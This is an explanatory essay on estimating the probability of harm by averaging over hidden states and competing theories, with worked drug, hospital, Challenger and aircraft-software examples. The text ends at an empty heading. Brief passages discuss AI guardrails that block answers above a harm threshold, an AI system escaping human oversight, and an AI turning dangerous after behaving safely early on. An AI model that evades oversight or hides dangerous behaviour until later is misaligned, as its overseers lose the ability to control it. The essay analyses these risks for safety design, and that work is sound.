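# Marginalising over uncertainty to estimate the probability that an action causes harm

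## The basic calculation

Marginalisation is a method in probability theory for calculating the probability of an event that depends on unobserved factors. One calculates the event's probability for each value those factors might take, multiplies it by the probability of that value, and adds up the results. Forecasters and safety engineers do this routinely. One can also use it to estimate, before anyone acts, the probability that an action will cause harm.

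The harm event, H, must be defined so that it either happens or does not. For example, H could be a patient having a serious reaction to a drug. Two kinds of uncertainty make the probability of H hard to estimate. The first is about the latent state, an unobserved fact about the present situation that affects the outcome, such as an undiscovered allergy. The second is about the theory, which here means a complete probabilistic account of how the situation works, including how often the drug causes a serious reaction in people with the allergy and in people without it. A doctor could know everything about the patient and still be unsure about the drug, or the reverse.

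### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the share of B's probability that also belongs to A:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided P(B) is not zero.

Three tosses of a fair coin all land heads with probability 1/8. If we know the first toss landed heads, the probability is 1/4, because four equally likely sequences remain and only one is all heads. Multiplying both sides of the definition of conditional probability, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), by P(B) gives the multiplication rule, P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B).

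The law of total probability follows directly. Split the possibilities into cases B₁, B₂ and so on that never overlap and leave nothing out. Then

P(A) = P(A | B₁) × P(B₁) + P(A | B₂) × P(B₂) + …

This sum is marginalisation in its simplest form. In their MIT course notes *Conditional Probability, Independence and Bayes' Theorem*, Orloff and Bloom calculate the probability that the second card drawn from a deck is a spade. It is 12/51 if the first card was a spade and 13/51 if it was not. The first case has probability 1/4 and the other 3/4, so the weighted sum is 1/4, the same as for the first card. The first card does affect the probabilities for the second, but someone who has not seen it has to allow for every card it might have been, and the effects cancel.

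Bayes' rule turns a conditional probability round:

P(B | A) = P(A | B) × P(B) / P(A)

The denominator usually comes from the law of total probability. People often confuse P(A | B) with P(B | A), and the two can be very different. Orloff and Bloom give the example of a disease that 0.5% of people have and a test that misses 10% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. Among 10,000 people, 50 are sick, and 45 of those test positive. About 498 of the 9,950 healthy people also test positive. The probability that someone with a positive result is sick is therefore 45/543, or 8.3%, which is much lower than most people guess. The disease is a latent state in this example, with a prior probability of 0.5% before the test and a posterior probability of 8.3% after a positive result.

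### The central formula

Bayes' rule works for theories too. In *Bayesian Updating* (2014), Orloff and Bloom imagine a drawer with four coins that look alike. Two are fair, one lands heads 60% of the time and one lands heads 90% of the time. Somebody picks a coin at random. Each type of coin amounts to a small theory of how the tosses will go, and the priors are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Before any toss, the probability of heads is

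0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.625.

If the coin lands heads once, Bayes' rule lowers the weight on the fair type to 0.40, lowers the weight on the 60% type slightly to 0.24, and raises the weight on the 90% type to 0.36. The same sum with these posterior weights gives a probability of 0.668 that the next toss lands heads. Statisticians call this the posterior predictive probability. It is the probability a person with this evidence should assign to heads on the next toss, even though no coin in the drawer has a 66.8% chance of heads.

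The probability of harm is a posterior predictive probability with one more layer, because each theory leaves the latent state open. Take every pairing of a theory with a latent state. For each pairing, find the probability of harm if the action goes ahead; multiply it by the probability of that state according to that theory and the data; multiply again by the posterior probability of the theory. Then add up all the products. In symbols, with *a* for the action:

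P(H | a, data) = Σ (over theories) Σ (over states) P(H | a, state, theory) × P(state | theory, data) × P(theory | data)

The result is the averaged harm probability. The formula applies the law of total probability twice, first over the states within each theory and then over the theories. It assumes that past data bear on harm only through the state and the theory, and that the choice of action carries no information about either. The second assumption holds for a doctor who is still deciding what to prescribe, but it may fail for an onlooker, who may learn something about the patient from seeing the doctor choose a strong drug.

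When the unknowns vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating with Continuous Priors*, use a bent coin whose chance of heads, θ, could be anything from 0 to 1, with a prior density of 2θ. The probability of heads is the integral of θ × 2θ, which is 2/3. After one toss lands heads, the density becomes 3θ² and the probability of heads on the next toss rises to 3/4. Integrals this easy are rare outside textbooks.

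*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the outer sum to a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Averaging their harm probabilities gives each member an equal vote. If some theories are more plausible than others, their holders get proportionally bigger votes. An obvious worry is that the member with the correct theory may be in the minority.

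This calculation is centuries old. Richard Price found Bayes's *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* among his late friend's papers, and the Royal Society heard it in December 1763. It dealt with inferring an unknown probability from observed successes and failures. Pierre-Simon Laplace put the method into general form, and the seventh principle in his *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* states the averaging rule in words. His example is an urn with two balls, each either white or black. Two draws, with the ball put back each time, are both white. The probability that both balls are white is now 4/5, and the probability that only one is white is 1/5, so the next draw is white with probability 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10. Someone with a better theory gets a different average. Laplace also applied the rule to the sunrise and got odds of 1,826,214 to one that the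 sun would rise tomorrow, but he immediately added that the odds are far better for anyone who understands what governs the days.

### A drug and a hidden allergy

Suppose a doctor is considering a drug for a patient who has a 2% chance of an allergy that nobody has tested for. H is a serious reaction. Two theories of the drug have survived the evidence so far, and both put the risk for an allergic patient at 0.30. On theory 1, which has a posterior weight of 0.9, the drug is almost harmless to everyone else, with a risk of 0.001. On theory 2, with a weight of 0.1, it also hurts one in twenty of the people who have no allergy, a risk of 0.05. (The numbers are invented.)

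Averaging over the allergy within each theory gives:

- Theory 1: 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00698, or 0.70%
- Theory 2: 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.055, or 5.5%

Averaging over the theories then gives 0.9 × 0.00698 + 0.1 × 0.055 = 0.01178, or 1.18%. Splitting this total into its four terms shows where the risk comes from.

| Theory | Allergy | Probability of the pairing | Risk of harm in it | Contribution to the average |
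|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.018 | 0.30 | 0.54% |
| 1 | no | 0.882 | 0.001 | 0.09% |
| 2 | yes | 0.002 | 0.30 | 0.06% |
| 2 | no | 0.098 | 0.05 | 0.49% |

Theory 2 has a tenth of the weight but accounts for nearly half of the risk. By far the most likely combination, a patient without the allergy and a drug that behaves as theory 1 describes, accounts for hardly any. A doctor who considered only that combination would estimate the risk at 0.1%, about a twelfth of the average.

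Given what the doctor knows, 1.18% is the right figure for the next patient, but it would be a poor forecast for a whole population. All the patients take the same drug, so whichever theory is true is true for all of them. If 10,000 such patients took it, about 70 would have a reaction on theory 1 and about 550 on theory 2. A number near 118 is unlikely on either theory.

Laplace made the same observation in *Théorie Analytique des Probabilités* about a coin that favours one side by an unknown amount. If nobody knows which side, the chance of heads on the first toss is still 1/2, but the chance of two heads in a row is higher than 1/4, because a first head is some evidence that the coin favours heads. For the drug, squaring 1.18% gives a probability of about 0.014% that the next two patients both have reactions, which is too low for the same reason. Squaring each theory's own risk and then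 averaging over the theories gives the correct figure of about 0.035%, two and a half times as high.

The posterior also changes as patients take the drug. One serious reaction in a patient of unknown allergy status would raise the weight on theory 2 from 0.10 to about 0.47, and the averaged harm probability for the next patient from 1.18% to 2.9%. One unharmed patient would lower the average only to 1.16%. Most patients would be unharmed under either theory, so one such case does little to distinguish the theories.

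### The risk threshold

A probability of 1.18% does not by itself tell the doctor what to do. That depends on what the drug is good for and how bad the reaction is. In the ninth principle of the *Philosophical Essay*, Laplace multiplies each benefit by its probability, does the same for each loss, and subtracts the second total from the first. Say the drug brings a benefit *b* if no harm occurs and a loss *L* if harm does occur, and that withholding it brings neither. Then giving the drug is worthwhile when (1 − p) × b is larger than p × L, that is, when the probability of harm p is below

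b / (b + L).

A risk threshold of 1% is appropriate when the reaction is 99 times as bad as the benefit is good, and a threshold of 2% is appropriate when it is 49 times as bad.

Medicine has used thresholds of this sort for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should withhold treatment. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without further tests, and between the two, the doctor should test first. The thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a similar check on AI systems, a guardrail that can block an action when its estimated probability of harm crosses a threshold. In *Safety from Honesty in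 a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues measure that risk against the risk of giving no answer.

If the threshold for prescribing the drug is a 1% risk of harm, a doctor who relies on the most likely theory estimates the risk at 0.70% and prescribes it, while one who averages across the theories estimates it at 1.18% and does not. An allergy test would help if it were cheap and accurate. For a patient it cleared, the average would fall to 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.59%, and both doctors would prescribe the drug.

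With a threshold of 2%, the doctor who averages has no objection to the drug, with or without the allergy test. But the risk is 5.5% on theory 2, so a doctor who refuses to act whenever any reasonably plausible theory puts the risk over the limit would not give it. A negative allergy test would not change this cautious doctor's mind, because a patient without the allergy still faces a 5% risk on theory 2. The doctor would keep refusing until there was better evidence about the drug itself, or until theory 2 had become too implausible to count. Whether the decision should depend on the average or on the worst plausible theory is disputed, and the following sections discuss disagreements like the one between these two doctors.

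## What counts as harm caused by the action

In the drug example, the harm event was a serious reaction to the drug, which cannot happen to a patient who never takes it. Most harms, however, can happen whether or not the action is taken. A sick patient may die with or without treatment, so a 16% chance of death under treatment could be a reason to treat or not to, depending on the chance of death without it. An analyst has to specify the action, the harm event, the time horizon and the alternative to acting before averaging over any uncertainty.

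An estimate of harm needs a specified time horizon, action and alternative. Over a hundred years, every patient dies whatever the doctor does, so no treatment changes the probability of death. Over a week, a major operation may seem to carry only risk, because its benefits come later. "Giving the drug" is also ambiguous, since it could mean one tablet or a lifelong prescription. A doctor might compare the drug with no treatment, the usual treatment or the best available one, and that choice can determine whether the drug looks safe or dangerous.

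### Observing an action and bringing it about

Evidence about an action usually comes from people who have already taken it, and they may differ from those who have not. In an invented hospital, half the patients have a severe form of a disease and half have a mild form. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The death rates are as follows.

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
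| Severe | 20% | 30% |
| Mild | 1% | 2% |

The treatment lowers the death rate among both severe and non-severe cases. But 80% of the treated patients are severe cases, so the death rate among the treated is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 1% = 16.2%. Only 20% of the untreated patients are severe cases, and their overall death rate is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%. Anyone who compared only these two rates would conclude that the treatment more than doubles the risk of death. Statisticians call this confounding, because severity influences both who gets the treatment and who dies.

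Pearl (1994), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, uses a barometer to distinguish observing something from bringing it about. A low reading is evidence that a storm is coming, but not if someone has forced the needle down. Ordinary conditional probability cannot express the difference, because "the barometer reads low" is true in both cases. Pearl therefore writes do(x) for an intervention that brings x about. The intervention overrides the mechanism that normally determines x and leaves all other mechanisms unchanged.

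In the hospital there are three mechanisms, and the probability of any combination of severity, treatment and death is the product

P(severity) × P(treatment | severity) × P(death | severity, treatment).

If we intervene and treat everyone, the doctors' habits no longer matter, so the middle factor drops out. Adding up what remains over the two levels of severity gives the adjustment formula:

P(death | do(treat)) = Σ (over severity) P(death | treat, severity) × P(severity)

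The probability of death is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 1% = 10.5% if we give the treatment and 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 2% = 16.0% if we withhold it. The death rates within each group are the same as before, but the weights have changed. Conditioning on treatment weights the groups by their share of the treated patients, 80 to 20, while intervening weights them by their share of all patients, 50 to 50. The formula for the averaged harm probability needs the same correction when its data come from other people's choices.

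The two calculations agree when treatment does not depend on severity, as in a trial that assigns patients to treatment by coin toss. They also agree among patients who are equally ill. But the adjustment needs both treated and untreated patients at each level of severity. If doctors treated every severe case, the records would contain nothing about how severe cases do without treatment.

Now suppose nobody recorded severity. The records show only that doctors treated half the patients, and that 16.2% of the treated patients and 7.6% of the untreated patients died. If the doctors had treated everyone, those who died in the half they did treat would still have made up 8.1% of all patients. Deaths in the other half could have added anywhere from 0 to 50 percentage points, so the death rate under universal treatment lies between 8.1% and 58.1%. By the same reasoning, the rate with no treatment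 lies between 3.8% and 53.8%, so the records are consistent with the treatment either preventing or causing many deaths.

More records of the same kind would not show whether the drug works and doctors gave it to the severe cases, or the drug kills and doctors picked patients at random. Both theories predict exactly the same totals, so Bayes' rule leaves their weights unchanged. With equal weights, the averaged risk of death is 13.4% with treatment and 11.8% without, which favours withholding a drug that actually helps. Improving on this requires a trial, a measure of severity or outside knowledge of how the doctors choose. Pearl also gives three rules for replacing interventions with observations. These sometimes make it possible to estimate the drug's effect despite a hidden common cause, for example when the drug works only through a measured intermediate step that the hidden cause affects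 only through the drug.

### Harm compared with what would have happened

Some researchers think that even correct intervention probabilities leave out part of what people mean by harm. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The probability of death is 20% with either treatment, but half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have recovered without it. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors favour treatment 1 because it kills nobody who would otherwise have lived.

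Richens and colleagues define an action as harming someone to the extent that the person would have been better off under a default action, which here is no treatment. Treatment 1 harms nobody and saves 30% of patients. Treatment 2 harms 10% and saves 40%. The net gain is 30 percentage points for both, and they prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Someone who maximises expected utility therefore gives a death caused the same weight as a death prevented. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from expected utility, equal to λ times the expected harm. When they applied this to a model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, a λ of 100 lowered the best dose from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. A dose somewhat below the usual optimum could cut expected harm by 90% while losing 2% of the drug's effect.

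Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, think that simply comparing an outcome with what would otherwise have happened misses some harms. In one of their cases, a military drone bombs what turns out to be a refugee camp, where nearby rebels were about to kill everyone. The refugees would have died either way, so both the plain probability of death and the simple comparison give a harm of zero, but most people would still say that the drone harmed them. Beckers and colleagues instead require that the action actually caused the outcome, and that the outcome was worse than a default level of wellbeing. To test for causation, they allow some facts to be held fixed while imagining that the action had not happened. If we hold fixed that the rebels did not kill the refugees, the refugees would have lived without the bomb. Richens and colleagues offer a more elaborate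 measure for complicated cases like this, and object that the definition by Beckers and colleagues sometimes classes harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute for most machine learning models.

The two groups also disagree about the two treatments. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) calculate that treatment 2 harms 20% of patients, because it causes every death that follows it, and that treatment 1 harms 16%, because four-fifths of the patients who die after it would have survived on treatment 2. If treatment 2 did not exist, treatment 1 would harm nobody on their definition either.

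An experiment can measure a plain outcome probability but not the share of patients harmed in the counterfactual sense, because no patient both takes a drug and goes without it. A trial of either treatment would find 80% survival against 50% in the control group, which is consistent with any harmed share from zero to 20%. If we are unsure which of the two mechanisms a new drug has and give each a weight of one half, the averaged probability of counterfactual harm is 5%. A larger trial would not change that figure, but other evidence, such as what the patients died of, could. *What's the Harm?* (2022) derives the tightest possible limits on the harmed share from what is known about each patient beforehand. It also makes a good case for caring about that share, since a change with no average effect can still hurt many people.

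Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, show that one can estimate a counterfactual penalty from data without hidden confounding only if it is a sum of terms that each involve a single possible outcome. In their example, a judge can release, supervise or detain someone before trial. One can estimate a penalty for detaining a person who would have committed no crime if released, but not an extra penalty for releasing someone who commits a crime that supervision would have prevented, because that penalty depends on two outcomes for the same person.

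Chance also makes it harder to say what counts as harm. *Russian roulette* (2024) considers swapping a gun that kills one time in six for one that kills one time in seven. Everyone should want to swap. But if we assume that the result of each spin is fixed in advance, and that the two guns' results are independent, then of every 42 players the swap kills on average 5 who would have lived and saves 6 who would have died. A rule that counts a death caused as more than 1.2 times as bad as a death prevented would favour keeping the deadlier gun. The paper instead compares the players' chances of survival under each gun, and by that measure the swap harms nobody. The same reasoning could remove the 10% harm from treatment 2, because if pure chance decides who dies, each patient exchanges a 50% risk of death for a 20% risk.

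Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that counting harmed patients can also lead in a circle. They invent three options for latent tuberculosis:

- With no treatment, one patient in six dies within a year and the rest keep the latent infection.
- Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave half with extensively resistant tuberculosis.
- Weak antibiotics cure one in six without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form.

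At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. These comparisons form a circle because a small harm counts as much as a large one and the baseline changes with every comparison. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) argues that preferences can be consistent if one defines them over the full set of possible outcomes, including those that do not occur. This answers the charge of incoherence only for someone who fixes the whole set of options in advance.

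A more practical objection is that giving extra weight to harm leads to more deaths. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) concludes that this will generally happen under a counterfactual rule, compared with one based on outcomes. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call the approach "dangerously misguided". For example, if Treatment 2 were the only treatment available, Richens and colleagues' rule would reject it for any λ above 3, and 30 more patients in every hundred would die. That is a strong reason to start from the plain outcome probabilities under the action and under the alternative. Counterfactual harm can still help to choose between options with similar outcomes, if someone understands the mechanism well enough to estimate it.

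### How likely and how bad

The probability of harm does not measure its severity. If one drug gives a tenth of its users a rash and another kills one user in a thousand, the first is a hundred times as likely to do some harm. If death is a thousand times as bad as a rash, the second has ten times the expected severity. In its proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission asked regulators to consider both the severity and the probability of a possible harm, as Beckers and colleagues note.

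A yes-or-no harm event can account for severity if it is defined to include only sufficiently severe harm. The definition must also specify how many people have to be harmed. A drug that harms one user in 10,000 has a 63% chance of harming at least one of its first 10,000 users, so a rule against harming anyone would eventually forbid almost every widely used medicine. Bengio and colleagues (2026) give the example of severe mental-health harm to some number N of initially healthy chatbot users. Designers who care about both rashes and deaths can define a separate event for each, with its own threshold.

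Using expected severity avoids drawing these lines, but it requires a number for how bad each outcome is, and people often refuse to act on the result. Beckers and colleagues describe a driverless car that has a one in a million chance of a fatal crash on a trip at the speed limit and half that chance at 80% of the limit. If death is a million times as bad as a quick trip is good, the slower speed has the higher expected utility, but most drivers choose the faster one. Beckers and colleagues account for this by letting people round tiny probabilities down to zero. That may describe drivers well, but it is a poor rule for estimating the risk of a rare disaster, because it replaces the probability being estimated with zero.

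### Measuring the added risk

Once there is a probability of harm under the action and another under the alternative, one can subtract them or divide them. Bengio and colleagues use a third measure for a guardrail that decides whether an AI system should release an answer. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The guardrail calculates

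excess log-odds = log-odds of H given do(release) − log-odds of H given do(abstain),

counts a negative result as zero, and withholds the answer if the excess reaches a threshold. Both probabilities have to come from interventions. In the hospital, the raw totals would make treatment look as though it added 0.85 to the log-odds of death, when in fact it lowers them.

| Change in the probability of harm | Difference | Ratio | Excess log-odds |
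|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 0.0009 points | 10 | 2.30 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 point | 2 | 0.70 |
| 50% to 60% | 10 points | 1.2 | 0.41 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 0.9 points | 1.01 | 2.31 |

A threshold of 1 would block the action that raises the risk from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 but allow the one that raises it from 50% to 60%. Over a million separate uses, the blocked action would cause 9 extra harms and the allowed one 100,000. A threshold of about 0.4 would also block the rise from 50% to 60%, but it would stop any action that raised a risk from 1 in a million to 1.5 in a million too.

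The difference is the right measure for weighing harms against benefits, because the extra expected loss is the difference multiplied by the size of the loss. Log-odds make more sense for events that should be almost impossible if the system produces no output, such as an AI system escaping human oversight, another example from Bengio and colleagues. A tenfold increase in the probability of such an event deserves attention even if the probability is still tiny. A designer who also worries about common harms could limit both the difference and the log-odds, and block any action that exceeds either limit.

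The log-odds measure can miss changes between very small probabilities. Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so Bengio and colleagues raise any probability below a chosen floor to that floor, and lower any probability above a chosen ceiling to that ceiling. If the floor were 1 in 10,000, a rise from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 would count as no change.

Small increases can also accumulate. Fifty answers that each add 0.1 to the log-odds of harm would each stay below a threshold of 1, but if the increases simply added up, together they would multiply the odds of harm by nearly 150. The assessment can thus depend heavily on whether "the action" means a single answer or the whole course of a system's use. Bengio and colleagues therefore set a separate limit for the whole course of use, and they acknowledge that checking single answers does not guarantee that the system stays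 within it.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Rejecting an action because its probability of harm exceeds a fixed limit assumes that abstaining is the cautious choice. Bengio and colleagues state this assumption and say that situations where abstaining is itself risky need a separate analysis. For example, a severely ill patient might have a 20% risk of death with treatment and a 30% risk without it. A doctor who refused any treatment with more than a 1% risk of death would leave the patient with the higher risk. Measuring only the risk added by the action avoids this mistake, because treatment lowers the patient's risk.

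But when doing nothing is very dangerous, almost any action looks acceptable by comparison. If a second treatment would reduce the risk of death to 5%, the first would still look better than doing nothing, even though choosing it over the second would lead to 15 more deaths per hundred patients. In such cases, it is better to compare each option with the best one available. Bengio and colleagues recommend giving AI agents that act in the world a conservative default action to fall back on when a proposed action looks riskier.

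People may disagree about what the default should be. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that finds a stationary car ahead and steers into a safety fence, injuring its passenger, Bob. Doing nothing would have hurt him much more. Bob claims that he could have avoided both collisions if the car had alerted him, but it would have hit the stationary car in 8 seconds, and the system allows drivers 10 seconds to respond. The car helped Bob compared with doing nothing, but it harmed him compared with the manoeuvre he has in mind, if he could have managed it in time.

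Changing the default can even reverse which of two actions counts as more harmful, with no change in the probabilities. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, medication keeps a patient stable at half of full health, while surgery restores full health but carries a small risk of death. Suppose that risk is 10%. If the default is full health, the medication causes a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of 0.1. If the default is the condition the patient has grown used to, the medication causes no harm and the surgery an expected harm of 0.05.

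### When the definition is vague

Designers may have to write H in ordinary language, and words like "serious" are vague. Bengio and colleagues suggest treating the meaning as one more unknown, with a probability for each interpretation. Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that "a serious reaction" means one that puts the patient in hospital, and a 0.3 probability that it means one that needs any medical attention. If the drug's risk is 0.5% on the narrow reading and 3% on the broad one, the weighted average is 0.7 × 0.5% + 0.3 × 3% = 1.25%. A doctor with a 1% limit would withhold the drug, even though its risk is below the limit on the more likely reading.

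The arithmetic is the same as for a hidden allergy, but the uncertainty is about what "serious" means, which no test can settle. The weights make most sense as a guess about what the people who wrote the rule would say it means, and it is better to ask them when there is time. Averaging can also hide an alarming interpretation. An interpretation with a weight of 5% and a risk of 10% adds only half a percentage point to the total, and the total leaves out any interpretation that nobody thought of.

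Bengio and colleagues think people should decide which events a guardrail counts as harmful. They consider this decision very difficult and do not claim to know the answer. They write that a definition good enough to withstand a powerful system searching for loopholes would arguably be enough to solve AI alignment.

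## Uncertainty about the theory itself

The doctor in the drug example had two theories to weigh, and one of them was right. In practice, the list of theories is longer and may leave out the true one, and the person doing the calculation may make a mistake.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

Even with a well-studied drug, a doctor can be uncertain about harm for several reasons. Part of the uncertainty is chance, because an allergic patient who takes the drug has a serious reaction 30% of the time and nothing the doctor could learn beforehand would predict when. Whether the patient has the allergy is a latent state. The exact risk for people without the allergy is an unknown parameter in a theory whose general form the doctor accepts. That general form could also be wrong, for example if the drug builds up in the liver and harms people only after months of use.

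Statisticians usually use "model" to mean a general form whose numbers are left open, so one model contains many theories in the sense used here. They average first over the possible numbers within each model, then over the models. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) derives both steps from the laws of probability.

Engineers call chance in the process itself aleatory uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) classes uncertainty as epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and as aleatory if not. On that definition, the uncertainty behind the 30% chance of a reaction could change from aleatory to epistemic if a discovery about the immune system led to a blood test for who will react. A National Academies panel on earthquake hazard concluded that the classification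 is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally epistemic.

Even the amount of epistemic uncertainty is open to dispute. Suppose a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. *Position* (2025) points out that epistemic uncertainty about such a coin is as high as possible if measured by how much the plausible theories disagree, but low if measured by how many remain.

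The averaged harm probability ignores all these distinctions. A 1% chance that a sound part breaks and a 1% chance that the part is already broken raise it by the same amount. *It's all in your head* (2026) defends this by arguing that a probability is a rational degree of belief, whatever the source of the uncertainty. That seems right for a single decision that nobody can postpone.

The distinctions matter when someone could collect more evidence or will act many times. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) considers a structure whose strength varies randomly around an average of 50 units, with a standard deviation of 10. The load on it varies randomly around an average of 20, with a standard deviation of 4, so the structure fails with probability 0.27%. But if the average strength could be anywhere from 45 to 55, and the average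 load and both standard deviations are also uncertain, the failure probability could range from about 0.005% to 2.8%. An engineer who sees only the average failure probability cannot tell that better measurements might change the design.

But more data of the same kind may not help. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) constructs a case in which no amount of ordinary data reduces the uncertainty, but one observation of a different kind removes it. Similarly, a trial could have settled the question at the hospital that never recorded severity, but more records could not.

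### Averaging compared with using the best theory

Bayesian model averaging is the statistical term for the weighted average over models. The common alternative is to pick the best-fitting model and use it as if it were true. *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024) notes that this amounts to giving the chosen model 100% of the probability, although the best model often has much less.

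Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, describes a 1980 Stanford University working group that forecast the price of oil using ten economic models under twelve scenarios. Its report concentrated on one "reference" scenario, under which the models' forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, with a 90% range of roughly $27 to $51. Governments and companies invested an estimated $500 billion based on forecasts like these. The actual price in 1986 was about $13, and one of the eleven neglected scenarios was similar to what happened.

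Draper recalculated the forecast by averaging over the scenarios as well as the models and allowing for ordinary forecasting error. A price of $13 was still unlikely, with about one-eighteenth the probability density of the most likely price, but it was no longer ruled out. The new forecast would have given investors a reason to hedge against a fall in prices, although it would not have predicted the one that occurred.

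Draper's other example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after a joint in one of its booster rockets failed. The night before, engineers and managers discussed whether cold weather would damage the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints. The forecast was 31°F, and no shuttle had flown below 53°F. Draper used records from the 23 earlier flights to compare six models of how the probability of erosion in a joint's main O-ring depends on temperature.

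| Model | Posterior weight | Mean probability of erosion at 31°F |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log curve | 0.282 | 97% |
| Logistic curve | 0.286 | 90% |
| Probit curve | 0.300 | 85% |
| Logistic curve, with leak-test pressure added | 0.064 | 88% |
| Logistic curve, with temperature squared added | 0.063 | 54% |
| No effect of temperature | 0.005 | 5% |

The first five models fit the past flights almost equally well and made nearly the same predictions at temperatures where shuttles had flown, but they disagreed about 31°F, where there were no data. The average probability of erosion at that temperature was 88%, close to the 90% from the logistic curve alone, so averaging would not have changed the advice, though it more than doubled the variance. An earlier analysis that relied on the logistic curve put the probability between 50% and 100%, while Draper's 90% range ran from 33% to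 100%.

Averaging tends to improve ordinary predictions only slightly. In a test on survival data, *FBMS* (2025) scored predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaging scored 0.666 against 0.662 for the best single model in one analysis, and 0.641 against 0.624 in the analysis with the biggest gain. The gain can be much larger when theories give similar predictions for the data but different predictions for the proposed action. In the drug example, averaging changed the doctor's decision.

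### Shared and independent risk

The shuttle had six booster joints. The same unknown effect of cold applied to all of them, so they were not independent given what anyone knew. Draper's averaged distribution implies about a 2% chance that all six would escape erosion. Giving each joint a single 88% chance of erosion leaves out this shared uncertainty, and treating the joints as independent would put the chance that all six escape at about 3 in a million.

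The same problem arises when someone repeats an action. Suppose an action has an averaged harm probability of 1%. Each repetition may have an independent 1% chance of causing harm, in which case the probability of at least one harm in 100 actions is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Alternatively, there may be a 1% chance that the action always causes harm and a 99% chance that it never does. The probability of at least one harm in 100 actions is then only 1%, but if the action is harmful, all 100 cause harm. The expected number of harms is one in both cases.

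Many real cases fall in between. For example, there might be a 10% chance that the action causes harm one time in ten, and a 90% chance that it never does.

| | Harm on the first use | Any harm in 100 uses | Risk on the next use after one safe trial | Risk on the next use after 100 safe trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a 1% risk | 1% | 63% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% chance of a one-in-ten risk | 1% | 10% | 0.91% | 0.00003% |
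| 1% chance of certain harm | 1% | 1% | 0 | 0 |

In the first case, a safe trial gives no new information, because the risk is already known to be 1%. In the middle case, one safe trial is weak evidence that the action is safe, because nine in ten trials would be safe even if the action were dangerous, but 100 safe trials are very strong evidence. In the last case, one safe trial proves that the action is safe.

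*The role of epistemic vs aleatory uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this to AI. It withdraws an earlier argument that if running an AI system for a month has a 5% chance of destroying the world, then running it for five years has about a 95% chance. It does so because some of the 5% may come from doubt about whether the system is dangerous at all, and that doubt does not compound over time. The post adds that early safe behaviour is weaker evidence of safety if an advanced system might turn dangerous later.

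One reply to the post shows that risk from lack of knowledge can also compound over repeated use. If 1% of all possible questions would make an AI system misbehave, and nobody knows which ones, then each new question carries a roughly independent risk. Estimating the risk of repeated use therefore requires knowing whether the uses are independent, not just whether the uncertainty is aleatory or epistemic.

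Aircraft certification relies on a mixture of shared and independent risk. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, suppose that a piece of software has no dangerous fault with probability *p*, and that if it does have one, it fails on any given flight with probability *f*. The probability of *n* flights without a failure is

p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)ⁿ.

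Only the second term shrinks as the number of flights grows. If the certifiers are 99% sure that the software has no dangerous fault, the chance that it fails at any point in the fleet's life is at most 1%.

Test flights alone could not justify that much confidence. An aircraft type may make 100 million flights or more, but perhaps only about 1,000 before certification. Rushby and his co-authors argue that certifiers need only enough confidence for the first six months, when few aircraft are flying. Those flights then provide evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger. The weak point is the 99%, which comes from judging how carefully people built and checked the software. Rushby and his co-authors propose asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that passed the same checks would ever fail.

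### The chance that the argument is wrong

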